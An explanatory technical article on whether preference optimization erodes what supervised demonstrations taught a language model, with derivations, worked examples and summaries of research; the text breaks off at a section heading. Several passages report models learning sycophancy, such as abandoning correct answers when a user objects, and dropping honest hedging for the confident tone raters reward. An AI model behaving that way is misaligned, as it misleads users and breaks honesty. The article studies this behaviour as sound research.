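# Does preference optimization erode what supervised demonstrations taught a model?

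## How demonstrations and preferences train a model

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and writes by sampling from them. Developers usually turn one into an assistant in two steps. First, they use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. Then they use preference optimization, in which they collect judgments about which of two answers is better and train the model to favor the preferred answers. Both steps adjust the same weights, so the second could undo some of what the first achieved. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. The question matters most to a developer who has used demonstrations to give a model a character, meaning a stable set of traits, values and manners, and wants that character to last through all later training.

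Demonstrations can teach a model to give candid advice and admit what it does not know. For example, when a user asks whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, the demonstration names the risk, explains that much depends on accounts the model hasn't been shown, and doesn't say whether to invest. After enough such examples, the model hedges in roughly the right places. Raters then compare pairs of its answers, and some of them, short of time, pick whichever sounds surer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports that raters make mistakes through haste or inattention, and that a confident tone can lead them to approve a wrong answer. Training on such choices may gradually remove the hedging, although nobody asked for that.

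Preference training seems to have shifted early chat models from hedging toward certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models: one with no fine-tuning, one with SFT, and one with further training on human preferences. The first two produced more hedges ("I think it's") than expressions of certainty, while the third did the reverse. These were released models, not a controlled experiment, so other differences between them may have contributed. The paper also scored typical phrasings with an open reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human judgments behind that reward model also disfavored hedges, but much less strongly, with hedges in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones.

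The drift can also be toward more hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, before and after preference training in which another language model did the judging. The share of responses with at least one hedge rose from 79% to 98% on one benchmark and from 11% to 55% on another. Preference optimization moves a model toward whatever its judges favour, including habits rewarded by accident, so it does not inherently make a model more confident.

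### The order of the stages

A model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard sequence after pretraining. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the resulting dataset held about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's own outputs on 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model trained on 31,000 prompts with a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, which pushed it toward answers that the reward model scored highly. The ranking, the reward model and the final optimization are together usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

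Many developers now add midtraining, a shorter run on selected document-style text, between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Tülu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, added a stage after preference training, which it called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this as replacing the learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based verifier. The verifier might check a final number against the known answer or run a program against its tests.

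The same institute's Olmo 3 went through the whole sequence, and its training data is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base models went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, followed by a stage for long documents. The Instruct version, which answers without a visible chain of reasoning, then received SFT on about 2.15 million prompts, preference optimization on about 260,000 and reinforcement learning on about 172,000. These stages overlap somewhat. The midtraining mix deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces, so the model was trained on answer-like text before SFT began, and the Instruct model's SFT started from a related model already trained on demonstrations of long reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised in November 2026, still organizes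 the field around the older recipe and places character training among topics that are "understudied or emerging".

### What each stage optimizes

Let $x$ stand for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. SFT on $N$ demonstrations minimizes the loss

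$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The only way to lower this loss is to raise the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The formula doesn't distinguish the features the developer cared about from the rest, so a hedge contributes as much to the loss as any other sequence of words with the same probability. No example shows the model what a bad answer looks like.

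Preference data supply that contrast. Each preference pair consists of a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to one prompt. To turn pairs into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the difference in reward:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

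Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises an answer's chance to about 73%. In the reward model above, plain statements led hedged ones by 5.89 points, which would correspond to winning 99.7% of comparisons. That is a far stronger preference than there was in the raters' data, although the scores came from a narrow set of questions about capital cities.

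A reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$ of its own, learns from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. RLHF then trains the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

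The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is normally the model as it stood after SFT. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the current model's answers. It equals zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. A larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies the KL term by $1/\beta$ instead, so a larger $\beta$ in its formulas means a weaker penalty.) According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto a few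 high-reward answers.

This objective does not include the demonstrations. Only the starting weights and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ carry over what the model learned from them. The KL term measures departures from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by probability alone, so swapping one greeting for another can incur as large a penalty as dropping a warning.

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, a reweighting of the reference model's answers by their reward, and Rafailov and colleagues used it to do without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

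$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The score $s_\theta$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable an answer is than it was under the reference model, and $\beta$ times that score serves as the reward. At the start, the score is zero for both answers and every pair contributes a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update pushes the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so the chosen answer can become less probable even as the loss falls, an effect called likelihood displacement.

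A model can learn from the difference between two answers even when imitating the better one makes it worse. In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model, made their reasoning model worse. The model improved when they paired such answers with poor ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B and ran DPO on the pairs.

The same recipe can also make a model more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) took a thousand factual questions that Olmo-3-7B answers correctly, had a simulated user object to each answer in eleven different ways, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. It did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Nothing in the preference data showed a model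 giving in to a user, and only 4% of the pairs involved more than one turn. But Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student apparently picked up this difference from their answers. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the chosen and rejected labels were swapped. SFT on the chosen answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. The effect depends heavily on the data, since the official Tülu 3 model, whose pairs a GPT judge had picked from the answers of many models, became slightly less prone to give in at its DPO stage.

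### Who writes the answers

Preference data are on-policy when the model being trained generated the answers, and off-policy when the answers come from somewhere else. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) contrasts PPO, which generates new answers during training, with standard DPO, which uses a fixed set prepared beforehand. A developer can still prepare that set from the model's own answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts pairs from a recent checkpoint as on-policy, and describes generating them in one batch before DPO begins, which avoids running a judge throughout training. Reinforcement learning researchers use a stricter definition, under which any answer that the current weights did not produce is off-policy.

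The distinction matters for erosion because on-policy pairs train a model to choose among responses it already gives, whereas off-policy pairs can pull it toward another writer's habits. Neither kind is better for every task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) compared them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a win rate that corrects for length. On-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO by 5.72% in mathematics and 7.02% in coding, but lost by 2.85% in creative writing and 3.29% in personal recommendations. Restaurant advice is closer to the last two tasks.

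Some developers now use models to write demonstrations as well. Human contractors wrote the demonstrations for the models that Ouyang and colleagues described. Ettinger and colleagues taught Olmo 3 to reason at length with roughly 2.2 million examples, and took most of the answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For the Instruct version, they replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. People still wrote many of the prompts, and the developers filtered the answers, for instance by running test cases against code. The judges may also be models, as they were for LLaVA. Proprietary developers disclose much less about their data, so outsiders can't tell what share of their demonstrations people write.

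Only part of the evidence on erosion therefore comes from demonstrations that people wrote as examples of good behaviour. In many open experiments, the demonstrations reflect the habits of an older or larger model, and no one would mind losing some of those habits. Erosion matters more to a developer who writes demonstrations to express an intended character, but fewer experiments cover that case.

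### Five things that can erode

Papers on this subject use words such as "forgetting" and "degradation" for quite different measurements.

The most literal measure of erosion is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. A researcher takes the answers from the SFT set and computes whether the model assigns them as much probability after preference optimization as it did before. This calculation is exact and takes little compute, but it is a weak measure of how the model behaves.

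A model may lose some of its ability to translate or answer reading questions after training that aimed only to make it helpful and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues found such losses on several public benchmarks and called them an alignment tax. They measured the losses against the original GPT-3, a pretrained model that had not yet learned from the demonstrations, so the losses need not involve anything the demonstrations taught.

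A model's answers can become less varied even if each one is still good. If a model offers the same three plots to everyone who asks for a story, a test that grades one answer at a time won't show the repetition.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods directly on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. SFT left the model well calibrated, while DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data made calibration worse. The rejected answers in that DPO run were random wrong labels or, for two of the tasks, an empty string, a much cruder contrast than in most preference data. A model's hedging in words also doesn't always track the calibration of its computed probabilities. LLaVA's extra hedges would indicate better calibration only if they appeared mainly in the answers it got wrong.

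Finally, erosion can affect values and conduct, such as whether the model still declines what it should, admits uncertainty, and holds to a correct answer when a user objects. This sense of erosion is the one that matters for character, and it is the hardest to measure because someone has to define the trait and judge each answer for it.

The literal and behavioural measures can give completely different results. Suppose only four answers to the restaurant question have any significant probability. We can then compare the model after SFT with two versions that preference training might produce.

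| | After SFT | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstration, word for word | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| A hedged answer in other words | 30% | 58% | 5% |
| Another hedged answer | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| A confident "yes, do it" | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| All hedged answers together | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Log-likelihood of the demonstration | −1.61 | −3.91 | −1.61 |

In version A the demonstration has become ten times less probable, but users would notice no change in candour. Version B has mostly lost its candour, even though the demonstration's log-likelihood is unchanged. The mismatch is worse for real answers, because the exact wording of a demonstration is a tiny fraction of what the model might write. A text of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a total probability of about three in ten quadrillion.

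Shapira and colleagues define a function $g(x,y)$ that equals 1 when an answer shows some trait and 0 when it does not, and they study its average over the model's own answers. Under gentle optimization, the trait becomes more common if answers that show it earn a higher average reward than answers that lack it. The size of the shift also depends on how often the model already showed the trait, and a model that almost always or almost never showed it changes little. This gives developers some reason to use demonstrations to make a trait nearly universal before preference training, although the result describes an idealized optimum and strong optimization can behave differently.

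A fall in an answer's likelihood still deserves attention, because other answers gain the probability it loses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the one that lost it, as in version A, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

### Results from neighbouring kinds of training

Some of the most quotable findings about forgetting come from training orders other than the usual one, in which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before preference optimization. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove that when DPO is followed by SFT, datasets exist for which training never reaches a good compromise between the two losses, however long each stage lasts. This is evidence that later fine-tuning can undo preference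 training. They also write, more generally, that a model gradually forgets its first stage of training during the second. For the usual order, they argue that even a KL penalty cannot prevent this, because the preference data cover different material from the demonstrations. That argument is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs similar care. A program that checks sums doesn't reward flattery or a confident tone, so Shapira and colleagues treat a bias toward agreement in such a reward as a specification error. In a learned reward, the same bias comes from the people or models who gave the feedback. Stage-by-stage measurements of one model, Olmo-3-7B, fit this reading. Its tendency to give in to users jumped at the DPO stage and then stayed level through reinforcement learning.

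Harm at that reinforcement learning stage, or the lack of it, is not evidence of whether preference optimization causes harm. The two kinds of training differ in more than their rewards, since Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL term from their reinforcement learning. The rewards were not all verifiable, either. About a fifth of the prompts for the reasoning model were general chat, where another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, sometimes without a reference answer for comparison. On those prompts, the training closely resembles preference optimization.

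## Why reward training moves a model away from its demonstrations

The RLHF objective is the reward for a model's answers minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a single prompt, the answer probabilities that maximize this objective can be derived in a few lines of algebra. They show how training changes the probability of demonstrated answers, even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimization.

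### The ideal solution

Fix a prompt and write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of answer $y$. The objective is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

Now build a new distribution. Multiply each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, then divide by the total, $Z$, so that the probabilities again sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

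Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. If we substitute that into the objective, most of it cancels and leaves

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*].$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$ itself.

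The change in any answer's log-likelihood follows at once:

$$\log\pi^*(y) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above $\beta\log Z$ and less likely if its reward is below it. This threshold is the same for every answer to the prompt, whether or not the answer was a demonstration. It lies between the average reward of the reference model's answers and the highest reward that any of them earns.

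Suppose the SFT model matches the demonstrations exactly, meaning that it gives each answer the same probability as the people or models who write the demonstrations. The average change over demonstrations is then

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*],$$

which cannot be positive. Unless reward training leaves the model as it was, the demonstrations become less likely on average.

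*On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proves this result and concludes that reinforcement learning inevitably damages what SFT achieved. The mathematics is right, but the conclusion makes the effect sound worse than it is. A model that matches its demonstrations exactly already has the lowest possible average loss on them, so any change must raise that loss. Even fine-tuning on better demonstrations would raise the loss on the old ones. *From r to Q* (2024) derived the same identity earlier to explain why the chosen answers in DPO pairs often become less likely when the SFT stage trained on those same answers.

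### A worked example

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. Half of the demonstrators write only "yes" (answer A). Another 30% write "yes" and add that the rice should cool quickly first (answer B), and the remaining 20% write a rambling page about rice (answer C). The SFT model has learned these proportions exactly. Raters care only about the safety advice, so B earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

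| | After SFT | After RLHF, $\beta = 1$ | After RLHF, $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bare "yes" | 50% | 33% | 3% |
| B: "yes", with safety advice | 30% | 54% | 96% |
| C: rambling page | 20% | 13% | 1% |
| Average demonstration loss (nats) | 1.03 | 1.15 | 2.67 |
| KL divergence that RLHF penalizes (nats) | 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

At $\beta = 1$, the multiplier for B is $e$, or about 2.72, so $Z = 0.5 + 0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.2 \approx 1.52$. Dividing each term by $Z$ gives the middle column. The losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so an increase of 0.69 means that a probability has halved. At $\beta = 0.25$ the loss rises by 1.64 nats, which makes a typical demonstration about five times less likely. At $\beta = 2$, where training is gentler, the loss rises by only 0.03 nats, and in this range halving $\beta$ roughly quadruples the increase.

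Most people would call this an improvement, since the model now nearly always gives the safety advice. But the rise in demonstration loss doesn't depend on what B contains. It would be exactly the same if B were a confident "yes, do it" to the user with the restaurant and hasty raters had preferred it.

The penalty in RLHF is also a poor guide to the size of this loss, because it measures the KL divergence in the other direction. The penalty averages over the new model's answers, while the demonstration loss averages over the old model's. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero in this example, the penalized divergence never exceeds 1.20 nats, but the demonstration loss grows without limit as A and C disappear. Researchers commonly report the penalized direction. Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, plotted reward against it to compare DPO with PPO on a sentiment task. A model can stay fairly close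 to its reference by that measure and still almost stop giving some answers that demonstrators often wrote.

### When demonstrations become more likely

No real SFT model matches its demonstrations exactly. It has usually seen at most one answer to each prompt, and it still makes mistakes that no demonstrator would make. If reward training removes those mistakes, some of their probability can shift to answers like the demonstrations.

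In general, the average change in the demonstrations' log-likelihood is their average reward divided by $\beta$, minus $\log Z$. Suppose every demonstration had been B, and the SFT model had learned to write B only 30% of the time. RLHF would then raise the log-likelihood of the demonstrations by 0.58 nats at $\beta = 1$ and by 1.16 at $\beta = 0.25$. Mild optimization can also raise the likelihood of demonstrations that strong optimization would lower. If half of the demonstrations were B, their average log-likelihood would rise by 0.08 nats at $\beta = 1$ but fall by 0.84 at $\beta = 0.25$, because weakening the penalty raises the average reward they must exceed, $\beta \log Z$, from 0.42 to 0.71.

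A developer can partly predict the outcome by scoring the demonstrations and a sample of the SFT model's own answers with the reward model. If the demonstrations score no better on average than the model's answers, the ideal solution makes them less likely on average, or at best leaves them unchanged. They may become more likely if they score much better.

All of this applies only to prompts that appear in the reward training. Niu and colleagues assume that both stages draw their prompts from the same distribution, but in practice the two sets of prompts often differ. The formula doesn't determine how a model's answers change on a prompt that only the demonstrations covered, because that depends on how the training generalizes.

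### Training in sequence

The ideal solution treats every prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training it on one prompt can worsen its answer to another. The lower bound that Fernando and colleagues prove for sequential training depends on this effect.

The proof by Fernando and colleagues uses a model with one adjustable number, $\theta$, trained on one preference pair and one demonstration. The pair and the demonstration concern different prompts and do not contradict each other, but lowering $\theta$ reduces the DPO loss, while raising it reduces the SFT loss. DPO runs first and pushes $\theta$ down. SFT then runs for the same number of steps and pushes it back above zero. Fernando and colleagues measure how far a weighted sum of the two losses ends above the lowest value that any $\theta$ could give. With equal weights and long enough stages,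 this gap is at least 0.257 for the sequential method.

Fernando and colleagues also looked for such conflicts in their real datasets, because one constructed case doesn't show how common they are. They matched each preference prompt with the most similar demonstration prompt. Most matches were only moderately similar, with cosine similarities of about 0.57 to 0.78, and shared mainly sentence structure. Some similar prompts had very different answers, but the researchers concede that this evidence of inconsistency is less conclusive than their constructed example.

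The usual order, with SFT first, would need its own proof because the SFT model becomes the reference model and so changes the DPO loss. This order may cause less forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that, in training for reasoning, SFT changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning did at every layer. It attributes forgetting to large SFT updates overwriting the small ones from reinforcement learning, and notes that the effect could reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger updates.

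Fernando and colleagues' evidence for the usual order, SFT before DPO, is experimental. They trained Pythia-1B and Llama-3-8B on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers and on 24,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4. When DPO came first, Pythia ended up biased toward the demonstrations, even after five epochs of DPO and only one of SFT. When SFT came first, Pythia ended up biased toward the preferences. In that order, sequential training reached a lower DPO loss than the joint methods they propose, but its demonstration loss was sometimes much worse and never clearly better. Whichever stage comes last has the advantage, though the size of the effect varies with the model. On Llama, the joint methods' combination of losses was sometimes only about as good as that of sequential training.

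### Training on both at once

The obvious remedy is to keep training on the demonstrations while the model learns from preferences. Fernando and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

The simplest method, which they call Mix, computes both losses at every step and minimizes a weighted sum. It works, but it took up to 53% longer than sequential training on Pythia and up to 58% longer on Llama. ALRIGHT avoids most of that extra time by choosing at random, with weighted odds, whether to train on a preference pair or a demonstration at each step. Fernando and colleagues prove that, over $T$ steps, its expected distance from the best weighted sum shrinks roughly as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, so with enough steps it can get as close as the developer likes. MAXRIGHT instead trains on whichever loss is currently further from its own minimum, after weighting. To save computation, it measures both losses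 only every ten steps or so. When it measured them only every 1,000 steps, training swung back and forth between the two objectives.

The Llama-3-8B results come from runs in which the sequential method used the usual order. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The win rate is how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the model's answer to the chosen answer in the preference data. Each figure is an average over three settings that gave preferences progressively more weight or more epochs.

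| | Average MMLU score (%) | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 72.9 | 60.7 |
| Mix | 73.0 | 84.8 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.3 | 87.1 |
| MAXRIGHT | 73.3 | 85.5 |

The MMLU gains are small and uneven. The largest gain at any setting is 2.8 points, and in two of the six same-setting comparisons ALRIGHT or MAXRIGHT did slightly worse than sequential training, although Fernando and colleagues describe both methods as consistently better. The win rates differ far more, by up to 31 points at a single setting. This seems odd at first, because sequential training ended with DPO and would be expected to do well on a test built from the preference data.

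The sample answers suggest a reason. Asked what goes in a tackle box, a sequentially trained model began "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks." The models trained jointly, with ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, gave orderly lists of fishing gear, much as GPT-4 would. Joint training had probably preserved the GPT-4 style of the demonstrations. That style was better than much of what the preference data contained, so in this case losing it made the answers worse. The judge was also a version of GPT-4 and may have favored answers that resembled its own.

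ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT need little more computation than sequential training once they are running, but preparing them takes computation too. MAXRIGHT requires an estimate of the lowest value each loss can reach, which Fernando and colleagues obtained from two separate training runs. All of the methods also need a reference model, and for Llama that was a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. So joint training replaces the second half of the usual sequence but keeps the first SFT run.

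In the rice example, adding the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations to the RLHF objective, with a weight of 0.25 and $\beta$ still at 0.25, gives a best model that writes B 73% of the time, A 19% and C 8%. The demonstration loss rises by 0.40 nats, compared with 1.64 under RLHF alone, but the average reward is 0.73 instead of 0.96. The logarithm of a probability falls without bound as the probability approaches zero, so the best model never gives zero probability to an answer that the demonstrators used. This includes the rambling page about rice, so joint training also preserves poor demonstrations.

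Similar methods train models to reason. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains on demonstrations and rewards in a single stage, and *UFT* also combines the two. Both aim to improve reasoning, so their success wouldn't show that joint training preserves the manner or values a model learned from demonstrations.

### Direct measurements

The cleanest test would measure the log-likelihood of human-written answers that the model never trained on, just before and just after preference optimization. Very few published experiments come close. Fernando and colleagues measured demonstration loss with the usual order of training, but GPT-4 wrote their demonstrations. Other researchers used human text but compared the finished model with the pretrained one, so their results combine the effects of SFT and preference training.

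Li, Shi and colleagues made the broadest comparison of that kind in *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024). They measured the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of Llama 2 and OLMo models before and after post-training, on nine collections of text that included Wikipedia, news stories, instruction data and OASST1, a set of conversations with an assistant. The post-trained models predicted all nine worse than their base models did, even the assistant data, which resembles what they had learned to write. They still did worse after both kinds of model were trained further on each collection. The lost likelihood is therefore not trivial to restore, though a longer run might have restored more of it. The post-trained models predicted their own text better than the base models did, as one would expect if the probability had moved toward a style of their own.

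Perplexity is averaged per token, so it can rise only slightly when a whole answer becomes much less likely. If the 1.64 nats from the rice example were spread over an answer of 200 tokens, perplexity would rise by less than 1%, though the answer would be only about a fifth as likely as before. A noticeable increase in perplexity on long texts therefore implies an enormous fall in the probability of each whole text.

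More recently, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on people's choices in psychology experiments instead of their writing. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, they computed how much probability models gave to each of the 25.9 million responses they collected from about 208,000 participants. Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Greater confidence alone doesn't explain the gap, because the post-trained models' top guesses were also less accurate. Not all later training has this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from such experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks. However, many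 of the study's responses are single key presses, and what people do in an experiment is often not what a developer would want an assistant to imitate.

Niu and colleagues measured the loss on held-out demonstrations as training switched from SFT to reinforcement learning. They taught Qwen3-0.6B to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, then rewarded it with +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. The demonstration loss jumped as soon as reinforcement learning began and ended higher than it had been before any fine-tuning. They present this as confirmation of their theorem, but the result doesn't fit the theorem well. The correct label was also the demonstrated answer, so by the formula the demonstrations should have become more likely, or stayed the same if their probability was already near 1. The loss may have risen because the reward was strict about format and training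 favored a wording slightly different from the demonstrations. Or the model may have assigned more probability to whichever label it chose, even when that label was wrong, which raises the loss steeply.

A similar mismatch appears in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), which examined reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics problems. The study sampled 16 solutions per problem from the model before this training and tracked their perplexity during the run. The identity for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ predicts a general rise, since these solutions came from the starting model. But the perplexity of correct solutions rose as well. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, every correct answer to a problem has its probability multiplied by the same factor, which is never less than one, so none should become less likely. Many such runs drop the KL penalty, and without it the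 objective doesn't determine how probability is shared among correct answers. Training can then concentrate on a few kinds of correct solution and make the rest less likely, even though all earned the same reward.

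## How direct preference optimization can lower the probability of preferred answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can lower the probability of chosen answers because its loss depends only on the margin between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. This effect is called likelihood displacement. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen and rejected answers a probability of 40% each, leaving 20% for all other answers. Training could then end in either of these ways.

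| | Reference model | Both answers fall | Chosen answer rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 40% | 20% | 73% |
| Rejected answer | 40% | 2% | 7% |
| All other answers | 20% | 78% | 20% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

When the probabilities of both answers fall, the log-probability of the chosen one drops by 0.69 and that of the rejected one by 3.00. The margin is the difference, 2.30. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.23, so the loss, $-\log\sigma(0.23)$, is 0.585. The last column has the same loss because the chosen answer also ends up ten times as probable as the rejected one.

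DPO evaluates only the answers in its dataset, which leaves the model free to move probability to answers outside it. RLHF does not leave this freedom, because its reward model scores whatever the language model writes and its KL penalty covers every answer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the freedom remains even at the lowest possible DPO loss. A model can shrink the probabilities of all the answers in the data by a common factor and give the remaining probability to any other answers without changing its loss.

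Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss favors lowering the rejected answer's probability. The loss's slope with respect to an answer's probability is proportional to one over that probability. At the point where both answers have fallen, taking a tenth of a percentage point from the rejected answer reduces the loss as much as giving a full point to the chosen one. The argument is weaker than it looks because training adjusts scores called logits, and the softmax function that turns logits into probabilities cancels most of the steepness. The shape of the loss allows the chosen answer's probability to fall, but it doesn't explain why that probability falls when every update pushes it up.

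### What pushes a chosen answer down

The explanation lies in the weights that the two answers share. Let $g_w$ be the direction in which the weights would move to raise the chosen answer's log-likelihood fastest, and $g_l$ the same for the rejected answer. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive how one small DPO step on a single pair changes the chosen answer:

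$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;\propto\; \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

The first term is the direct increase in the chosen answer's probability. The second is the side effect of lowering the rejected answer's probability, and it is large when the two probabilities depend on the model's weights in similar ways. When the answers are unrelated, the second term is close to zero, so the chosen answer's probability rises.

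Similarity alone is not enough to lower the chosen answer's probability, because $g_w \cdot g_l$ can exceed $\|g_w\|^2$ only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$. If the answers are identical, the terms cancel and the pair does not change the model. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports one such pair in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, where both answers were "Female." In another pair, both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one adds that he is the protagonist.

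The balance can also change during training. When Jian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, the log-probability of the chosen answers rose slowly and then declined, while that of the rejected answers fell throughout. The bracketing quantity $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$ went from positive to negative over the same run.

Other pairs in the dataset can also lower a chosen answer's probability. When Kim and colleagues took one DPO step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the probabilities of unrelated answers barely changed. An answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, although it was not in the data. When a single step covered a whole dataset, many chosen answers became less likely. The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that an update for one answer also changes the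 probabilities of similar answers elsewhere in the data.

### No, never and yes

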